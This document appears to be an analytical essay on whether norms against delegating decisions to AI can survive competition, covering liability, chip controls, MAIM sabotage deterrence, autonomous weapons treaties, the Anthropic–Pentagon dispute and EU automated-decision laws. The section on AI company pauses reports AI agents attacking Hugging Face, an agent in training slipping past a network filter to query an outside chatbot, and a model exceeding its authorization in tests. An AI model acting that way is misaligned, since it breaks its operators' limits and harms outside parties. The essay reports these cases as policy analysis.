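Liability, under which people harmed by a decision can sue, needs fewer inspectors. But it penalizes bad decisions rather than delegation itself. A company that delegates to a reliable system will rarely have to pay, so liability encourages better systems and may speed the transfer of authority. It can delay delegation while it is still dangerous, but it does little to prevent the gradual loss of human influence when machines work well.

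Tan proposes stricter liability for the most powerful systems. Developers would pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, and admits that nobody could raise that much. But in his formula developers lose the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while in his description they lose it for any uncertified deployment. If the loss were certain, the deposit in the example with a disaster of 100 would need to be 40, not 200. Even at that ratio, nobody could raise the deposit for a global catastrophe, but a developer might be able to for a smaller accident. Tan also warns that a state might gladly forfeit a deposit if the alternative was domination by its rival.

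### Closing markets and withholding chips

Governments or customers could instead refuse to buy from organizations that delegate too much. If T is 5 and R is 3, breaking the norm would remain worthwhile until a company lost 40 per cent of its payoff. If T is 21, the company would have to lose 86 per cent. A very large market could impose losses on that scale, but a single customer or small country could not.

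Buyers also have a reason not to exclude sellers who breach the norm, since delegation may make what they buy cheaper. Even without this incentive, the governments that could have punished Iraq for using gas against Iran mostly preferred not to. The threat of exclusion is more credible where buyers have their own reasons to insist on human decisions, as a hospital's insurer might, or where a profession controls who may practise.

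Advanced AI chips are easier to withhold because few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers need a licence for each sale and that inspectors check where the chips end up. Offenders would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Chips could also verify their own location and stop working if they crossed a border illegally or failed to get regular authorization.

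The three authors mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Withholding chips has a serious flaw as a punishment for delegation, because a chip's location doesn't show how much authority people have given to the system it runs. A court could hand its sentencing to a program that needs very little computing power. Chip controls would be far more useful against projects that need huge data centres, and less useful against the country that designs the chips or a rival that learns to make its own.

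### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a much harsher deterrent for rival great powers. They argue that any major state would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the system would endanger that state whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

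A state would start by spying on a rival, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers and power supplies of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are fairly easy. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against the fastest missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, but they want states to strengthen it by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and opening them to inspection.

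MAIM matters for a norm against delegation because its proponents would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which machines design their successors without people, as a reason for sabotage. Such research is an extreme form of delegation, and MAIM is the only punishment considered here that might deter a great power from it.

The same work also describes ordinary delegation, in which managers who refuse to rely on AI "find themselves outpaced by competitors who do". It does not propose bombing as a response to such delegation, and the threat would not be believable.

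Critics doubt that sabotage would deter even the extreme case. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is a clear line and AI development has nothing like it. In Anthropic's account of its own research, for example, the share of work that Claude leads has risen gradually while people still supervise it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can both monitor and stop in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it will be for states to observe each other's progress.

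The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raised a different objection, that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. In the game, a breaker that sabotage merely returned to R would lose nothing by trying, so sabotage can deter only if it leaves the breaker worse off than that. If the failed attempt also used up money and left the breaker with 2.5, sabotage would have to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time to deter a breach. If the attempt left it with only 1, an even chance of success would be enough.

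Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is pre-emption and that critics wrongly judge it as retaliation. A saboteur therefore doesn't need to wait for an attack, and the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They say vague red lines can deter too, since no state has tested how destructive a cyberattack on America would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Even a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the work.

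These replies address the problem of red lines better than the problem of cost. Pre-emption makes the size of the punishment less important, but only if rivals can see the project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise makes stability depend on each side having enough ability to see and sabotage the other's projects. If states protected their projects well against hackers and spies, rivals could stop them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres also has the weakness of massive retaliation, because carrying it out could start a war that both sides would lose.

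*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, breaks the argument into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay the American project by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are his own guesses, but because he co-authored an early critique, they suggest that the idea is not absurd, though it can't be relied on.

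MAIM also depends very little on a norm. States would sabotage a rival to protect themselves, as realists expect, and Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will "adapt to strategic realities". But a shared rule could make the threat safer, because a state that knows which projects its rivals consider intolerable is less likely to start one unknowingly.

### How the punishments compare

| Response | Cost to the breaker | Would anyone carry it out? | Where it might work |
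|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating in return | Loss of the lead | Almost certainly, because it pays | Hardly anywhere, unless rivals respond very fast |
| Fines | Large for a company, if repeated | Yes, if the state does not want the breach itself | Companies whose decisions inspectors can test |
| Liability | Depends on the damage | Victims will sue if they know about the harm | Unreliable systems |
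| Closing markets | Large if many buyers join | Doubtful when delegation lowers prices | Professions and regulated services |
| Withholding chips | Severe for large projects | Likely against weaker rivals, less so at home | Large data centres |
| Sabotage | Loss of the project, possibly war | Plausible for covert attacks, doubtful for missiles | Fully autonomous AI research by a rival state |

Fines and market rules are most credible against companies, while the harshest punishments apply only to a few state-backed projects. This leaves a large gap, which includes armies and government departments that gradually delegate authority to AI. States have no regulator above them that could fine them, and no rival would risk a war over whether officials or AI systems really approve another state's tax assessments.

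### Making the lead less valuable

If nobody can punish a breach, it may help to reduce what whoever commits it gains. In the AI-like case, if a company that delegates alone has to share its gain with its rival and keeps 3.5 instead of 5, the weight needed for restraint falls from 0.95 to 0.83. If it keeps only 3.1, the weight falls to 0.5. Tan finds a similar effect in his race. In the example with a disaster of 100, both sides wait as long as their common interest requires only once the loser's share of the prize reaches 40 per cent.

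Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have looked for ways to reduce the danger without threatening attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience and want to make AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. Hardening infrastructure conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a government can't fully pursue both. A rival might also see a government hardening its data centres as preparation for a breach.

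A promise to share the gain also has a credibility problem, because the winner has to keep it after winning. A court can hold a company to its promise, but as Delaney observes, a state with overwhelming superiority would no longer face the usual international pressure, so its rivals have little reason to believe any promise it makes beforehand. Sharing the gain therefore suits companies under one government much better than it suits rival states, which have the most to fear from losing.

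## How have existing limits on machine decisions fared when they became costly?

Governments and companies already reserve some decisions for people, so we can check the arguments about gains and punishments against what those governments and companies have done. The cases differ mainly in who is worse off when the limit is kept, and by how much.

### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

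The Lima statement is not a treaty, so a later government could drop the promise without breaking any law. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems. Biden left office two months after the statement, but American policy also has support from Congress, which declared in the annual defence act in December 2024 that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

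The statement also covers very little. A president who had a few minutes to decide and relied solely on an AI system's account of an incoming attack would still be complying with it.

Almost nobody in power wants to let machines launch nuclear weapons on their own, but the idea has had supporters. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that their engineers considered a system that would launch the missiles without human involvement. The leadership rejected it and built one called Perimeter, in which a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider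 an automated response.

Realists can easily explain states' reluctance to automate nuclear launch. A false alarm could trigger a launch that leads to the country's own destruction, and few rulers want to hand over that decision anyway. Most nuclear states also have a safer way to guarantee retaliation, using submarines that can survive a first strike.

A constructivist would ask why Soviet leaders, who had a military reason to automate, still wanted an officer in the bunker. They may have thought that only a person should give such an order, but they may equally have distrusted Soviet electronics. Breaking the limit has seldom looked worthwhile, so its survival is weak evidence of whether a norm was needed. A better test would be a nuclear state losing confidence that its leaders or submarines would survive an attack.

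### Autonomous weapons

Armies have more to gain from autonomous weapons, since a drone that picks its own target doesn't need a radio link that the enemy can jam. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

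On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine abstained, including China and Iran.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the convention's members start negotiating binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that this effort failed when the members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument". The experts will also recommend its legal form, so Anews points out that a binding agreement is possible but not guaranteed.

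The length of the mandate was also a compromise. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, while campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the work finished in a year.

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons could kill unlawfully and leave nobody accountable. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to act before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict or control, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest.

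The United States, Russia and Israel have each argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. American officials add that accurate machines might spare civilians. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't mean a person must approve every strike. Russia also raised procedural objections at the Geneva conference. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that these objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to keep the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine.

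A realist would point out that the states voting no included the United States, Russia and Israel, which are leading developers of these weapons, and North Korea, which had boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo the week before the conference. Many of the 163 supporters could vote yes without giving up anything they had or expected to build. Support was also lower in Geneva, where a vote might have led to obligations. Just over 95 countries backed a treaty there, according to Stop Killer Robots. China neither opposes a treaty nor helps to bring one about. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring binding rules "when conditions have ripened".

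The pattern isn't perfect. France has a large arms industry, yet on 22 October it joined about 50 countries in describing human control over the use of force as urgent. The United States was already developing these weapons in 2023, when it voted for a milder General Assembly resolution on them, so a change of government probably explains part of its later opposition.

Constructivists can also point out that the opponents defended the existing law and did not claim a right to let machines kill at will. The American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI in its war with Iran but added that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By Kratochwil and Ruggie's test, a military that feels it has to give this assurance recognizes a norm. But it gives up nothing by saying so, and outsiders can't easily check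 whether the assurance is true.

Armies have shown some restraint in using autonomous weapons, or have at least been slow to adopt them. Activists told CNA that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Nobody knows how much of this is due to moral reluctance and how much to the machines still making mistakes, and public opposition may weaken as the machines improve.

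Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Campaigners against landmines took their case outside the same convention in the 1990s and got the Ottawa ban, but Russia, China and the United States did not join it. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably also bind the countries with the least to gain from breaking it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

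Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is a better test, because the company kept its limits after the government threatened to punish it for them.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

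On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kulveit and colleagues expected rivalry to push states towards delegation in this way.

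Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to drop either limit and gave a different reason for each. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He thought current AI was not reliable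 enough to run them, although they might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to help improve its reliability, but the department had not accepted.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

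The department mainly argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, so by its own account it was defending its right to choose. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also recalled being told in December that the department would have to phone the company to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the department, arguing that it could not be certain of a system whose maker reserved control over lawful military uses.

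Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge, ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it in public. She noted that the department had vetted the company and praised its product for two years while the same limits were in force. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Amodei that they were "very close". Lin also found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

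On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic had done this, whatever its motives, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they worried that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage when commanders expected it to. They also held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions.

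The two courts' findings about control are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Anthropic can't access or change a model the Pentagon already has, but it does decide how to train the next one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security (MeriTalk). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

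Most theories of norms say that other people punish whoever breaks the rule, but here the most powerful actor punished Anthropic, which had kept it, and a competitor was ready to take the business. A realist would expect both, and would add that Anthropic's restraint didn't bind the department, which could go to suppliers who, Hegseth said, had never raised such concerns.

The realist would have more trouble explaining Anthropic's refusal itself. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. The company had a reason to estimate high, and it ended up losing much less than it feared. The appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But Amodei could not have known in February that this would happen. He may have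 expected to win in court, or thought that giving way would drive off staff and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its caution. Both reasons are self-interested, although the second holds only if those staff and customers care about the limits.

Anthropic's explanation is constructivist. The company told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Others in the industry seem to share some of this view. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities, as did a group of retired senior officers. The limit on surveillance is stronger evidence for this explanation than the limit on weapons. Withholding a product from a use it can't yet handle is ordinary product safety, like printing a maximum weight on a ladder. By Amodei's reasoning, the limit on weapons could be dropped once the systems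 became reliable, but the limit on surveillance could not, because better AI makes surveillance more dangerous.

Both sides also claimed to be defending human authority. Anthropic did not want machines to choose whom to kill, and Hegseth did not want "unelected tech executives" to overrule a president. Park's point about stacked delegation partly supports Hegseth's claim, since a model's supplier influences what its users decide. This dispute is close to what Goddard and Larkin call norm contestation. A government that wants more freedom to delegate can use an attractive norm, such as human authority, to get it.

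### Pauses by AI companies

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

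In a single week, Anthropic gave up one limit and refused to give up two others. Realists can explain the difference by what Anthropic stood to lose. Refusing the Pentagon risked its business with one large customer and that customer's contractors, whereas an open-ended pause could have left it permanently behind, with no influence over how anyone else built AI. This fits Wendt's concession that competition limits how far a norm can shape an actor's interests. A constructivist could reply that Anthropic saw itself as a careful company at the frontier, and that it could not have stayed at the frontier through a long pause. But if a company's identity requires it to keep up with its rivals, acting on that identity will often lead to the same choices as self-interest.

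OpenAI paused or delayed work on its models several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

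OpenAI lost time and probably sales during these pauses, while its competitors kept working. The realist explanation is still strong. A company whose software breaks into other companies can expect lawsuits and new regulation, and customers won't trust an agent that ignores its instructions. The pauses were also far shorter than the one Anthropic had promised. A constructivist might point out that OpenAI stopped without a court order, and that it treated an AI exceeding its authority as a reason to stop even when the harm was slight, as it seems to have been in September, but a company that feared a repeat of July would have done the same.

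These measures limit which models a company trains or releases, but customers can hand over as many decisions as they like to a model once it is on sale, so none of the measures is a norm against delegation. Only the September pause came close, because it stopped OpenAI's best models from acting through tools at all. But OpenAI meant the pause to last only until it had better safeguards, after which people could trust the models with more.

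### Laws that require a human decision

The European Union's AI Act deals with delegation more directly. For high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers, it requires that people be able to understand the output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and switch the system off. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Officials said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. They also worried that European firms were falling behind American and Chinese ones, which is the reason a realist would stress. The EU postponed the duties before they had cost anyone much, but did not repeal them.

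An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, has been in force since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, another court made it pay €584,000.

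Later that year the EU's highest court went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that if a bank relies heavily on a computed score when deciding on a loan, the score itself can count as the automated decision, even if a bank employee formally makes the decision. Both courts looked for what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even where a person had formally signed off.

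California similarly bars employers from leaving a dismissal entirely to software. Before that ban, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless tools. Since January 2025, another California law has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

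Even when the law requires a human to make a decision, that person may barely consider the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster. A doctor's name was on every refusal, which might be enough under a careless reading of a law like California's.

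Realists can easily explain laws of this kind, because courts can make it cost a company more to skip human review than to carry it out. The law also binds every employer in the state, so a company that pays for human review doesn't lose business to a local rival that skips it. It may still lose business to a rival abroad, and legislators know this. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025, and the European Commission proposed narrowing the EU's version the same year.

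Realists explain less well why voters and legislators wanted these rules when most of the organized money was on the other side. Workers and patients have an obvious interest in avoiding wrongful decisions, but that interest would justify requiring accurate decisions, whoever or whatever made them, while these laws require a human decision. As with autonomous weapons, support for the rules will probably last longer if it rests on a belief that people are owed a human decision than on fear of machine errors. No court has yet had to enforce one of these laws against a company that could show its software decided better than its staff.
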